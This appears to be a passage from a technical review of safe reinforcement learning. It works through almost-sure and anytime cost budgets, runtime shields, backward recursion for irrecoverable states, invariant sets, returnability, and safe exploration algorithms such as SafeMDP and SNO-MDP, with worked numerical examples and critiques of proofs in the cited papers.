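
A different conversion starts from a budget that must hold in every run:

Pr[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ B ] = 1

Sootla and colleagues turn it into a step-wise constraint by tracking what is left of the budget. Let z₀ = B, and after each step let

zₜ₊₁ = ( zₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ) ) / γ

Dividing by γ allows for the fact that later costs count for less. Working through the steps gives

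zₜ₊₁ = γ⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ( B − Σ γᵏ c(sₖ, aₖ) ), with k running from 0 to t

so zₜ₊₁ is at least zero exactly when the total up to and including step t is within the budget. By the update rule, zₜ₊₁ is also at least zero exactly when c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ zₜ. The two conditions are therefore the same. Finally, if costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so a run that ends within the budget was within it all along. The budget holds for the whole run if and only if

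c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ zₜ for every t

This is a step-wise constraint whose threshold is the remaining budget.

Wachi and colleagues include this result in their survey as Lemma 1, but the sum in their statement stops one step early, leaving out the current cost. Suppose the budget is 1, and an agent incurs no cost until the last step, when it incurs a cost of 5. The sum in the lemma is zero, which is within the budget, but the last cost is above the threshold of 1. Their proof uses the full sum, so the error doesn't affect their conclusions about almost-sure budgets.

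The new threshold is the remaining budget, not the τ = 0.2 of the ten-step example. The policy that incurs a cost of 1 at a single step passes because the whole budget is still available at that step, though the threshold is then zero for the rest of the episode. The policy with one disastrous episode in ten fails at the second step of that episode, where it incurs another cost of 1 with no budget left. The conversion therefore prevents low-cost episodes from offsetting a high-cost one, but it still allows a single step to use up the budget for a whole episode.

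The agent needs z in its state because the right action can depend on the cost it has already incurred. Suppose an agent takes two steps and its total cost must not exceed 1. The first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the second, the agent can do nothing, or incur a cost of 1 for a reward of 100. If it knows the first cost, it can take the reward whenever that cost was 0 and earn 50 on average. Without that knowledge, taking the reward always risks exceeding the limit, so it must do nothing and earns nothing. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, give a related example with two locations, ten steps and a limit of 5, where adding the accumulated cost raises the number of states from 2 to 20. Costs in that example are predictable, so tracking the time step would work equally well, but it wouldn't if costs were random.

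To train the agent, Sootla and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty on every step after the budget runs out. If the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite expected cost, the best policy for the new problem is the best policy that never exceeds the budget. Computers can't train with infinite penalties, so the method uses a large number n. Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimal values approach those of the infinite version as n grows. For any given n, though, the best policy may still accept a small enough chance of exceeding the budget. If a shortcut at the last step earns an extra reward of 1 and exceeds the budget once in a thousand runs, a penalty of 200 lowers the average return by only 0.2, so the agent will take the shortcut.

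On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the cost limit, but the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since ordinary costs in that task lie between 0 and 1.

Each policy was tested on 100 runs. When the method was applied to three standard learning algorithms on a simpler pendulum task, every run stayed within the budget, while methods that limit the average total cost had some runs that exceeded it. Completing 100 runs without a violation does not establish safety with probability 1, because a policy that exceeds the budget 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. In Safety Gym, where the robot's state has around 50 dimensions, a few runs exceeded the budget. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training.

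Putting the budget in the state also lets the designer change it after training. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked fairly well with budgets of 40 and 80, though some runs exceeded them. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better.

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to control what a language model writes. The state is the prompt, the text so far and the remaining safety budget, and an action adds the next token, which is a word or part of one. A separate model scores the harmfulness of the partial text, and each score reduces the budget. The system, InferenceGuard, compares several possible continuations and favours those that are likely to be useful without using up the budget. Ji and colleagues avoided a Lagrangian method because it would usually require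 retraining the language model, and because the penalty weight is hard to tune when the limit must hold almost surely.

Under the theorem behind InferenceGuard, an optimal policy with a finite expected cost is safe almost surely, meaning with probability 1. In tests, InferenceGuard produced safe responses 100% of the time with Beaver-7B-v3, which had been trained for safety, but only 91.04% of the time with Alpaca-7B, which had not. The theorem assumes that the system finds the optimal policy, but in practice it searches a limited number of continuations, and an unsafe model may not generate a good one. Even a perfect search would guarantee safety only as the scoring model measures it.

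*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, from September 2026, extends the approach to never-ending tasks in which the agent maximises its average reward.

### Never over budget at any moment

The derivation above assumed that costs are never negative. When a resource can be replenished, some costs are negative, so a final total within the budget no longer means that the agent stayed within it throughout. Suppose a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station, where it could add 30. The trip would use a net 30 litres, within the 50-litre budget, but the car would run out of fuel before reaching the station.

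McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a constraint that covers such cases. An anytime constraint requires the running total to stay within the budget at every moment, almost surely:

Pr[ c₀ + c₁ + … + cₜ ≤ B for every t ] = 1

where cₜ is the cost at step t, and refuelling counts as a negative cost. When all costs are zero or positive, this is the same as requiring the final total to stay within the budget in every run.

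They prove that an agent can always do as well as possible with a policy that depends only on the time, the current state and the total cost so far. The policy doesn't need to be random, unlike the best policy for an expected budget. Their algorithm first works forwards from the start, listing every combination of state and total cost that the agent could reach by taking only actions certain to stay within the budget at that step. It then solves the enlarged problem in the ordinary way, working backwards. This second stage matters because an action can stay within the budget now and still lead to a point from which every option breaks it.

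The number of combinations can be very large, and McMahan and Zhu prove that the problem itself is hard. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. Each step of an episode offers one item. Taking it adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, and leaving it adds nothing to either. The best policy that keeps total cost within the bag's capacity then solves the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP. This is true even with one state, two actions and no randomness. With two budgets, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that stays within both.

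An expected budget makes the same problem easy, because the agent can take an item half the time and use half its weight on average. This is also why small changes in the budget matter much more under an anytime constraint. If a valuable item weighs 1 and the budget falls from 1 to 0.999, an agent with an expected budget can still take the item 99.9% of the time, but an agent with an anytime constraint can never take it.

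Practical cases are often easier to solve, because the difficulty depends on how many different running totals can occur. If all costs are multiples of 0.1 and the budget is 1, only eleven totals are possible from zero to the budget. Fifteen items with arbitrary weights can produce as many as 2¹⁵, or 32,768, totals. In the 2023 version of the paper, McMahan and Zhu report that their exact method took about a minute on a problem of that size.

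They also propose rounding costs down, so that many totals become equal. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy within the budget but may overspend by up to a small amount the designer chooses. With a permitted excess of 10%, the method handled 100 steps in about two seconds. The budget in that test was too large to run out, so the test measured only speed. A designer who can't accept any excess can start with a smaller budget, but then the policy isn't guaranteed to earn close to the best possible reward, and the method may not find a policy at all.

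A fixed threshold such as c(s) ≤ τ avoids this difficulty because the cost the agent has already accumulated does not affect what it may do next.

### Why expected budgets convert differently

Wachi and colleagues also claim that an ordinary expected budget is a special case of a limit on the expected cost at each step, E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ τₜ. They set τₜ equal to the expected remaining budget, E[zₜ]. The arithmetic is correct for any one policy, but the expected remaining budget depends on how much of the budget the policy has already used, so each policy gets its own thresholds. In the step-wise problem, the designer fixes the thresholds in advance.

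In a two-step episode, let x be the expected cost of the first step and y that of the second, each between 0 and 1. A total budget of 1 allows the pairs with x + y ≤ 1, which form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fixed thresholds τ₀ and τ₁ allow the pairs with x ≤ τ₀ and y ≤ τ₁, which form a rectangle. A rectangle that includes both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also includes (1, 1), where the total cost is twice the budget. A rectangle inside the triangle covers at most half of the triangle's area, and reaches that maximum when both thresholds are 0.5.

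So if policies can produce all these pairs, no set of fixed thresholds allows exactly the same policies as the budget. The survey's definition of a conversion requires an exact match, so its claim is false as stated. Fixed thresholds that add up to no more than the budget are still a safe substitute, but they rule out some policies that the budget allows.

The claim can be repaired by putting the remaining budget in the state, as before, and treating c(sₜ, aₜ) − zₜ as the cost. The condition

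E[ c(sₜ, aₜ) − zₜ ] ≤ 0 for every t

has a fixed threshold of zero and is equivalent to the expected budget. But it offers no more protection than the budget did. Take the policy that costs 1 at every step in one episode out of ten. Its average cost at each step is 0.1, and its average remaining budget falls from 1 at the first step to 0.1 at the last, so it passes every time.

### Turning a budget into thresholds at run time

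Under the remaining-budget rule, an agent may spend everything at once. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, spreads the budget over the remaining steps instead. Its method works on a policy that has already been trained. Before each action, a program called a shield calculates a threshold:

τₜ = g × (remaining budget) / (remaining steps)

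The factor g lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to the number of remaining steps to avoid division by zero. If the cost of the policy's chosen action would exceed τₜ, the shield replaces it with a safer action. In the experiments, the cost reflects how close the car comes to other vehicles or the edge of the road, and the shield substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

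With a budget of 1, ten steps and g = 1, the first threshold is 0.1. The threshold stays there if the agent spends exactly 0.1 at each step, and rises if it spends less. If the agent spends nothing for nine steps, the threshold at the last step is 1, the entire budget. This is the opposite of the paper's description, in which the shield becomes stricter as the budget runs down. As long as the shield enforces the threshold, the agent never spends more than an equal share of what is left, so the equal share for later steps can't shrink. Only the traffic factor g can tighten the limit. A designer who needs every step to stay below 0.2 would have to add a separate cap.

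The method keeps the total cost within the budget because the agent can never incur more cost than remains. This assumes, as the paper states explicitly, that an action with a cost below the threshold is always available, but a fast-moving car that is already boxed in may have no such action.

In tests on four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change in the traffic, adding the shield to a driving policy reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction ranged from 83.8% at intersections to 96.3% on a racetrack. The tests didn't include a shield with a fixed threshold, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the budget and how much would have come from any program that blocks risky actions. The measurements are also noisy. In the merging task, the unshielded car had a collision rate of 0.1992 at the second-highest level of change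 but only 0.0254 at the highest, where one would expect more collisions.

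## Safe states from which danger cannot be avoided

An agent that checks only whether its current state is safe may notice danger too late. Suppose a car drives along a row of cells towards a wall. Its state consists of its speed v and the number of free cells ahead. At each step the driver brakes, holds or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1. The car then moves forward by as many cells as its new speed. The top speed is 4. If there aren't enough free cells, the car crashes. The risk c is 1 in a crash and 0 otherwise, and τ is 0.5, so every state without a crash is safe.

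A car at speed 3 that keeps braking moves 2 cells, then 1, and then stops, so it needs 3 free cells. From speed v, it needs

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

free cells. At speed 3 with 2 free cells, the car still satisfies c(s) ≤ τ, but it will crash at the second step even if it brakes at once. No other action helps, because braking leaves the car both slower and farther from the wall than holding or accelerating would.

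Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every sequence of actions from it leads to one. They point out that a driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop. In the example, a car at speed v that cannot stop in time crashes within v − 1 steps, so with a top speed of 4, looking 3 steps ahead is enough.

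Machines that don't move can have the same problem. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a gas turbine that produces more power with more fuel but can also develop a damaging vibration called humming. At each step, the humming is multiplied by twice the new fuel level, which the controller can lower by only 0.05. If the controller cuts fuel at every step from the highest level, 0.95, the humming still peaks at about 17.6 times its initial strength. Moderate humming may therefore already be too strong for the controller to prevent damage.

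### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Xiong and colleagues find such states by working backwards, much as dynamic programming does for rewards. Let U be the set of unsafe states. Let Δₜ(s, a) be the set of states that can follow if the agent takes action a in state s at step t, meaning every s′ with a probability above zero. At the last step of the episode, Uₜ is simply U. For each earlier step,

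Uₜ = Uₜ₊₁ ∪ { s : for every action a, Δₜ(s, a) contains a state in Uₜ₊₁ }

In words, the recursion adds a state if every action has some chance of leading into the set found so far. The states it adds to U are the potentially unsafe ones. The safe actions in a state are those with no such chance:

Aₜ(s) = { a : Δₜ(s, a) contains no state in Uₜ₊₁ }

At the last step every action counts as safe, because the episode ends there.

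The first backward pass adds the states in which the car crashes immediately even if it brakes. The second adds the states in which braking leads to a state from the first pass, and so on.

| Speed | Free cells needed | Free cells in states added by pass 1 | By pass 2 | By pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | none | none |
| 3 | 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | none |
| 4 | 6 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 |

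The second pass adds the state with speed 3 and 2 free cells. Braking there moves the car 2 cells and leaves it at speed 2 with no free cells, a state added in the first pass. A fourth pass adds nothing, and the final set contains exactly the states where a car at speed v has fewer than v(v − 1)/2 free cells.

According to the table, the safe actions at speed 2 with 3 free cells are braking and holding speed. Accelerating would move the car 3 cells without a crash, so a rule that only covered the next step would allow it. But the car would then be at speed 3 right in front of the wall, so the recursion excludes accelerating.

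Near the end of an episode the sets are smaller. If the car is at speed 3 with 2 free cells and has only one move left, the episode ends before the crash, so the car has satisfied the constraint. A designer who cares about what happens after the episode has to choose a longer horizon.

### When a feasible policy exists

A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint almost surely. Xiong and colleagues argue that a feasible policy exists exactly when the start state lies outside U₁. In the example, if the episode is long enough, a car that starts at speed 4 has a feasible policy with 6 free cells but not with 5.

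In one direction of the argument, the start state is outside U₁, so it has a safe action, which leads only to states outside U₂. Those states have safe actions too, and so on to the end. Each Uₜ includes all the unsafe states, so an agent that takes these safe actions never enters one.

For the other direction, suppose the start state is in U₁. Whatever the agent does, it has some chance of moving to a state in U₂, from there to one in U₃, and eventually to an unsafe state. The chance of the whole chain is positive because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. For example, if each move has a 10% chance, a chain of three has a 0.1% chance.

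This second direction requires transition rules that stay the same over time, as they do for the car. Xiong and colleagues let the rules change from step to step, so their claim can fail. Suppose a robot starts on a drawbridge that opens after step 2. A robot still on the bridge at step 2 will fall whatever it does, so the bridge belongs to U₂. The recursion copies all of U₂ into U₁, which classifies the start as potentially unsafe, although the robot can drive off at step 1 and stay safe. Replacing the first Uₜ₊₁ in the formula with U fixes this, because then only the states that are actually unsafe carry over automatically. If the rules never change, both versions give the same sets.

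Once the agent has the sets, it can maximise reward as usual, except that the maximum in the Bellman equation covers only the safe actions. The sets don't depend on the reward. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) use this separation and argue that finding the safe actions is easier than finding the best one, because each action is either safe or unsafe. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) extends the approach to agents that may suffer a limited amount of damage, by including the amount still allowed in the state.

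### Invariant sets

This recursion appeared half a century earlier in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) starts from the set of permitted states, removes every state from which no control is certain to keep the system within the set, and repeats this with the smaller set. Removing a state from the permitted set means adding it to the unsafe one. When the transition rules are fixed, his procedure is therefore the same as the dynamic programming that Xiong and colleagues call novel.

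If there are finitely many states and controls, the removals stop after a finite number of rounds. The remaining states form the largest control-invariant set within the permitted states. A set is control-invariant if, from each of its states, some control keeps the system in the set at the next step. The system can then stay there forever, so the guarantee no longer depends on when an episode ends. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control-invariant sets from forward-invariant sets, which the system never leaves under one particular controller. For the car, the states with at least v(v − 1)/2 free cells form a control-invariant set. This set is forward-invariant for a driver who always brakes, but not for one who always holds the speed.

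With infinitely many actions, an agent that can survive any given number of steps may still be unable to survive forever. For example, an agent might have to choose one of infinitely many corridors, one of every length, each ending in a pit. It can last any given number of steps by choosing a long enough corridor, but it will eventually reach the pit. Bertsekas shows that the recursion can fail in this way and gives conditions that rule this out.

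Wang and colleagues also calculate how much room for error the agent has. Write s′ for the state that action a leads to. With the risk threshold τ, their equation becomes

M(s) = min{ τ − c(s), maxₐ M(s′) }

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, whereas M(s) is the smallest margin below the threshold from now on, assuming the agent acts to keep that margin as large as possible. The agent can stay safe forever if M(s) is at least zero. In the car example, the risk is minus the number of free cells, τ is zero, and cells beyond the wall count as negative. M(s) is then the number of free cells minus v(v − 1)/2. At speed 3, M(s) is 2 with 5 free cells and −1 with 2 free cells. If actions have random results, the equation must use the worst possible next state, as Hans and colleagues did in a similar equation for the lowest future reward.

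In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a small simulated car has to stay on a race track. The safe region shrinks inwards from the track's edges as the car's speed rises. Slowing down from the top speed of 1.5 metres per second takes about 1.1 metres at full braking, and the workspace measures only 6 by 4 metres.

The car's state has five components: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the computation needed to solve such problems on a grid grows exponentially with the number of components. With 100 grid points per component, a problem with two components needs 10,000 points, and the race car problem needs 10 billion.

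### Possible dangers and probable ones

The recursion uses probabilities only to determine which transitions can happen. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading into the set is therefore as unsafe as one with a 50% chance, as the almost-sure constraint requires. *Assured RL* (2020) expresses the same idea with a function that is 0 if some policy is certain to avoid unsafe events and −∞ if every policy leaves some chance of one. Bertsekas points out an advantage of this approach, which is that the designer needs to know which disturbances are possible but not how often they occur.

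No policy is feasible if every action has even a tiny chance of disaster. Suppose that at each step, whatever the driver does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that another vehicle hits the car. The first backward pass then adds every state. A driver who stops in time has about a 0.1% chance of a collision over 1,000 steps, and one who accelerates into the wall is certain to crash, but the constraint rules out both policies.

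Xiong and colleagues exclude such worlds by assuming that the start state is outside U₁. Their learning algorithm depends heavily on this assumption, because it ignores risk in any state where it finds no safe action. If it detected the one-in-a-million collisions, it would maximise reward, even if that meant driving into the wall.

The usual response is to allow a small probability of failure, which requires the agent to estimate probabilities. Castellano and colleagues compare tolerating no damage with tolerating some, using a set of machines that each cause damage with a fixed but unknown probability. If no damage is acceptable, the agent can drop a machine the first time it causes damage, and it will never drop a harmless one. However, the agent needs 1,000 tries on average to detect a machine that causes damage once in 1,000 uses. If some damage is acceptable, one incident is not enough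 to reject a machine, so the agent needs a statistical test. The test sometimes rejects an acceptable machine and may be inconclusive for machines whose probability of damage is just below the limit.

Banning every treatment that might lead to death could leave a doctor with nothing to prescribe. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) looks for dead ends, which are states from which an intensive-care patient will die regardless of treatment. Its rule is to avoid each treatment with a probability proportional to its chance of leading to a dead end. The paper found evidence of dead ends in records of patients with sepsis. A dead end is much worse than a potentially unsafe state, where every action has some chance of disaster but the patient may well survive.

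Tolerating some probability of failure also makes an action's safety depend on the past. Suppose an agent may fail in at most 2% of runs, and a useful action has a 1% chance of failure. The agent can take the action twice, for a total risk of 1.99%, but a third time would raise the total to 2.97%. Whether an action is acceptable in a given state can therefore depend on the rest of the policy. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an example of this kind and conclude that safety is a property of policies, not of states or actions. With a limit of zero, there is no allowance to use up, so a fixed list of safe actions for each state and step is enough.

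A designer can keep the list and still allow some risk by deleting the least likely transitions before running the recursion. If the deleted transitions have a total probability of at most one in a million for each state and action, a policy that takes only the safe actions has at most a 0.1% chance of a violation in 1,000 steps, which satisfies a joint chance constraint with ξ = 0.1%. For the car, deleting the random collisions brings back the original table. However, the designer needs good estimates of very small probabilities.

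### Being able to get back

Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that a recalled agent must be able to return is a different test. A skier who goes down into a valley without a lift may be in no danger, but can't get back up. If the recall comes at a random time T, the exploration policy must satisfy

Pr[ the agent gets back to its starting state from its state at time T ] ≥ 1 − ξ

The probability covers both random movements and the agent's uncertainty about its surroundings. Even if a way back exists, the agent may not know which way it is. If it knows that it can return either by going up or by going left, but not which, a single return policy may fail half the time. Deciding whether an acceptable exploration policy exists is NP-hard in general, so the paper uses a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.

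The tests of the method used grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where the agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. In one case, the agent could move east towards unexplored ground, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block its return. The move was therefore safe with probability 80%. An agent that had to be certain of returning didn't make the move, while one with a lower safety requirement did.

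On a simulated area of Mars, the rover could go down slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, and exploring with a guaranteed return was impossible. When a 2% probability of failure was allowed, the rover could explore, and it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as a rover with no safety constraint, which soon got stuck in a crater. When 30% was allowed, it learned more than eleven times as much. The constraint made exploration more productive in this test because a rover stuck in a crater can't explore anything else.

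Such a crater also shows how returnability differs from the test of Xiong and colleagues. If the crater has a flat floor and walls too steep to climb, a rover at the bottom can stay on flat ground forever. It is in an invariant set of safe states, so it passes their test, but it fails the returnability test. Ruling out such safe dead ends makes sense while the rover is exploring, but would be a mistake if the crater floor were its final destination.

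A state can also pass Moldovan and Abbeel's test and still be potentially unsafe. For example, a robot might be on a conveyor belt that it can't leave, which runs through a pool of water and then back to the start. While the robot is still dry, its state is returnable even with ξ = 0, because it is certain to get back. But the state is potentially unsafe, because the robot has to go through the water first. Turchetta and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a way back that passes only through safe states. If the agent can also remain safe once it is back, a state that meets this stricter requirement cannot be potentially unsafe.

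## Exploring unknown terrain without leaving safe states

The backward recursion in the last section starts from a list of unsafe states. A rover on unmapped ground has no such list, so it has to establish that a slope is safe before driving onto it.

Safe exploration of unknown terrain is impossible without further assumptions. If slopes could jump from 5° to 60° between neighbouring cells, an agent could not infer anything about one cell from measuring the next. Turchetta and colleagues make the problem solvable by adding assumptions about where the agent starts, how it moves and what the terrain is like, all of which their algorithm, SafeMDP, requires.

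The rover starts in a set of states known to be safe, and it can travel between any two of them without leaving the set. This set can be a single flat cell if the rover can stay on it. Each action is also assumed to have one known outcome, but real wheels slip. If a command to drive north could also take the rover north-east, the algorithm would have to check both cells.

The terrain has to change gradually. Formally, the risk is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a known number L such that

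|c(s) − c(s′)| ≤ L d(s, s′)

for any two states, where d(s, s′) is the distance between them. If L is 5° per cell, the neighbour of a 10° slope can't be steeper than 15°.

### Predicting risk from nearby measurements

SafeMDP predicts the risk of unvisited states with a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model for unknown functions. It treats the function's values at any set of states as random numbers with a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(s, s′), which is the covariance of the values at s and s′. With the usual kernels, nearby states have similar values, and the values of distant states are almost independent.

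Suppose the rover measures a value y at state s₁, with noise of variance v. The prediction for any other state s is then a normal distribution with

mean μ(s) = k(s, s₁) y / ( k(s₁, s₁) + v )

variance σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k(s, s₁)² / ( k(s₁, s₁) + v )

With many measurements, vectors and matrices replace the single numbers. The variance depends on where the rover has measured but not on the values it measured.

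Turchetta and colleagues model the height of the ground in this way. Before any measurement, each height has a standard deviation of 10 metres. With their kernel and a measurement error of 7.5 centimetres, one measurement reduces the standard deviation to about 0.9 metres at a distance of 1 metre, 4.1 metres at 5 metres and 8.5 metres at 14.5 metres. To stay within a 25° slope, the ground may rise by at most 47 centimetres over the next metre, so the rover needs several nearby measurements to show that the next cell is safe.

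The algorithm turns each prediction into a confidence interval for the risk, with the ends

l(s) = μ(s) − √β σ(s) and u(s) = μ(s) + √β σ(s)

A larger β makes the intervals wider and the rover more cautious. After each measurement, the algorithm keeps only the overlap between the new interval and all earlier ones, so the intervals never widen.

### How SafeMDP expands the safe region

At the start of each round, the rover has a region X of states that it has certified as safe. The algorithm first looks for all states s that pass a risk test:

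u(s′) + L d(s, s′) ≤ τ for at least one s′ in X

If the risk at s′ is at most u(s′), and risk changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the risk at s is at most u(s′) plus L times the distance between s and s′.

A state that passes joins X if the rover can reach it from X in one move and can get back to X through states that also pass. The second requirement keeps the rover out of craters it couldn't leave.

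The algorithm then works out where a measurement could enlarge the region. A state s in X is an expander if

l(s) + L d(s, s′) ≤ τ for at least one s′ that has not passed the risk test

In other words, s′ would pass if the risk at s turned out to be as low as its interval allows. The rover takes the shortest path through certified states to the expander with the widest interval and measures the risk there. It stops when no expanders remain or all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy η.

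Suppose seven cells lie in a row. The threshold is 25°, L is 5° per cell, and the rover can stay or move one cell left or right. It has certified cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 4 passes the risk test because the upper end for cell 3 is 19°, and 19 + 5 = 24°. The rover can drive there and back, so cell 4 joins the region. Cell 5 fails because its lowest upper bound is 19 + 10 = 29°.

| Cell | Interval for its slope | Width | Lower end plus 5° per cell to cell 5 | Expander? |
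|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° to 10° | 4° | 6 + 20 = 26° | No |
| 2 | 8° to 16° | 8° | 8 + 15 = 23° | Yes |
| 3 | 9° to 19° | 10° | 9 + 10 = 19° | Yes |
| 4 | 8° to 26° | 18° | 8 + 5 = 13° | Yes |

Cell 4 has the widest interval of the three expanders, so the rover goes there and measures. Suppose the measurement narrows cell 4's interval to between 15° and 19°. In the next round, cell 5 passes the test, since 19° + 5° = 24°, so the region grows again.

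The expansion can also stop too early. If the slope of cell 5 is 21°, even a perfect measurement gives an upper bound of 21 + 5 = 26° for cell 6. The rover then avoids cell 6 even if its actual slope is a harmless 22°, because the smoothness assumption also allows 26°.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Turchetta and colleagues adds completeness to the safety guarantee described earlier. Write R_η for the largest region that a rover could certify from its starting set by repeating these steps if it knew the risk of certified states to within η. R₀ is the region it could certify with perfect knowledge of those states. After finitely many measurements, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the rover's region X satisfies

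R_η ⊆ X ⊆ R₀

Exploration is therefore complete only relative to the smoothness assumption. In the row of cells, a 22° slope at cell 6 lies outside even R₀.

The proof needs intervals that contain the true risk of every state in every round. For the t-th measurement, it uses

β = 2N + 300 Iₜ log³( t / ξ )

where N is a bound on how sharply the risk function varies, and Iₜ is the most information that t measurements can provide about it. These intervals are enormous. With N = 1, Iₜ = 1 and ξ = 5%, the tenth measurement already requires intervals that extend 211 standard deviations in each direction.

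The theorem also gives a number of measurements that is certain to be enough, namely the smallest t with

t / ( β Iₜ ) ≥ C |R₀| / η²

where |R₀| is the number of states in R₀ and C depends on the noise. For 1,000 states, an accuracy of 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the answer is more than a trillion, even if Iₜ is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that their algorithm needs few measurements, but only their experiment supports this. The theorem shows that the number is finite.

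### The rover experiment

The experiment used β = 2, which under the paper's formula gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations in each direction. If the model is correct, a move whose upper bound exactly meets the threshold has about an 8% chance of exceeding it. The experiment also used the intervals directly to certify moves, and used L only to find expanders, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The rover had some extra protection because the threshold was 25° and it could climb 30°.

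The map was the patch of Mars mentioned earlier, divided into cells of one square metre. It has a hill too steep to climb and a crater the rover can't leave. Safety depended on the direction of travel, since a slope can be too steep to climb but safe to descend. Each method ran for 525 rounds or until it attempted an unsafe move.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach, and it stayed out of the crater. Turchetta and colleagues then removed its parts one at a time:

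- Without expanders, the rover simply measured wherever it was most uncertain. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.
- Without the requirement to be able to return, it soon reached a place from which no safe path led to its next target.
- Without the risk test, it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

This is good evidence that each part is useful, though it comes from a single patch of ground. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the Gaussian process to make the rover both safe and effective, which is a weakness because a rover on unknown ground can't test different settings to find which ones keep it safe.

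### Collecting reward as well

SafeMDP only maps the safe region. Most missions have another purpose, such as photographing interesting rocks, and a rover that first certifies every cell may waste most of its time.

SafeExpOpt-MDP, which Wachi, Sui and two co-authors published in 2018, explores and collects reward at the same time. It compares a state's value if the rover may use only states certified as safe with its value if every state that might be safe is safe. The difference shows how much reward certifying more states could add. According to Wachi and Sui, the method keeps the rover safe but doesn't guarantee nearly optimal reward, and in their tests the rover sometimes ended up in a place with mediocre reward because the method had not expanded the safe region enough.

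Their own algorithm, SNO-MDP (for "safe near-optimal"), separates the two tasks. The rover first expands the safe region much as in SafeMDP. It then stays inside that region and looks for reward, which it also has to learn by measurement. It values each state at the upper end of the confidence interval for that state's reward, so it tries promising places until it has learned how much reward they give. Because the region is now fixed, the search for reward can't lead the rover anywhere unsafe.

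The algorithm tracks two sets to decide when to switch. The pessimistic set contains the certified states. The algorithm computes the optimistic set by repeating the same expansion with the lower ends of the risk intervals, so this set includes every state the rover might still be able to certify.

In the early-stopping test, the rover plans a route through the optimistic set, using the lower end of the reward interval for each certified state and the upper end for every other state. This makes leaving the certified region look as attractive as possible. If the best plan still stays within that region, the rover stops exploring.

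For example, suppose the rover is on a certified cell A, worth between 5 and 6 per step. Its neighbour B may be safe and is worth at most 8 per step. With γ = 0.9, staying on A forever is worth at least 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, and staying on B forever is worth at most 80. The plan moves the rover to B, so exploration continues. If B were worth at most 4 per step, the plan would keep the rover on A, and it could stop exploring.

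This test assumes that every cell in the optimistic set is safe, so it often keeps the rover exploring too long. A more practical version multiplies the value of each move by the probability that the next cell is safe. Suppose B is safe with probability 90%. Going to B for one step and then returning to A is worth 0.9 × (8 + 0.9 × 50) = 47.7, and staying on B is worth about 38, because the factor of 0.9 applies again at every step. Both are below 50, so the rover stops exploring, although B is probably safe and may be worth 60% more than A. Wachi and Sui therefore give no guarantee on reward for this version.

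The safety guarantee above holds in both phases with probability at least 1 − ξ (Wachi and Sui write Δ for ξ). They also prove that the reward eventually gets close to the best possible within the region the rover can certify as safe.

The proof that this still holds with the original early-stopping test has a gap, because it assumes that the best policy stays within the cells the test's plan leads to. After the switch, the rover looks for reward only in those cells, not in the whole certified region. Suppose one certified cell is worth between 5 and 6 per step, and another between 4 and 10. The plan uses the lower bounds, so it always leads to the first cell, and the rover never learns whether the second is worth 10. Searching the whole certified region would avoid this problem.

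Wachi and Sui tested the methods on their 40-by-30 map of Mars, with a smooth, randomly generated reward. The table compares each method's reward with that of a rover that knows all slopes and rewards in advance.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| Slopes and rewards known in advance | 1.00 |
| SNO-MDP, practical early stopping | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, original early stopping | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 |
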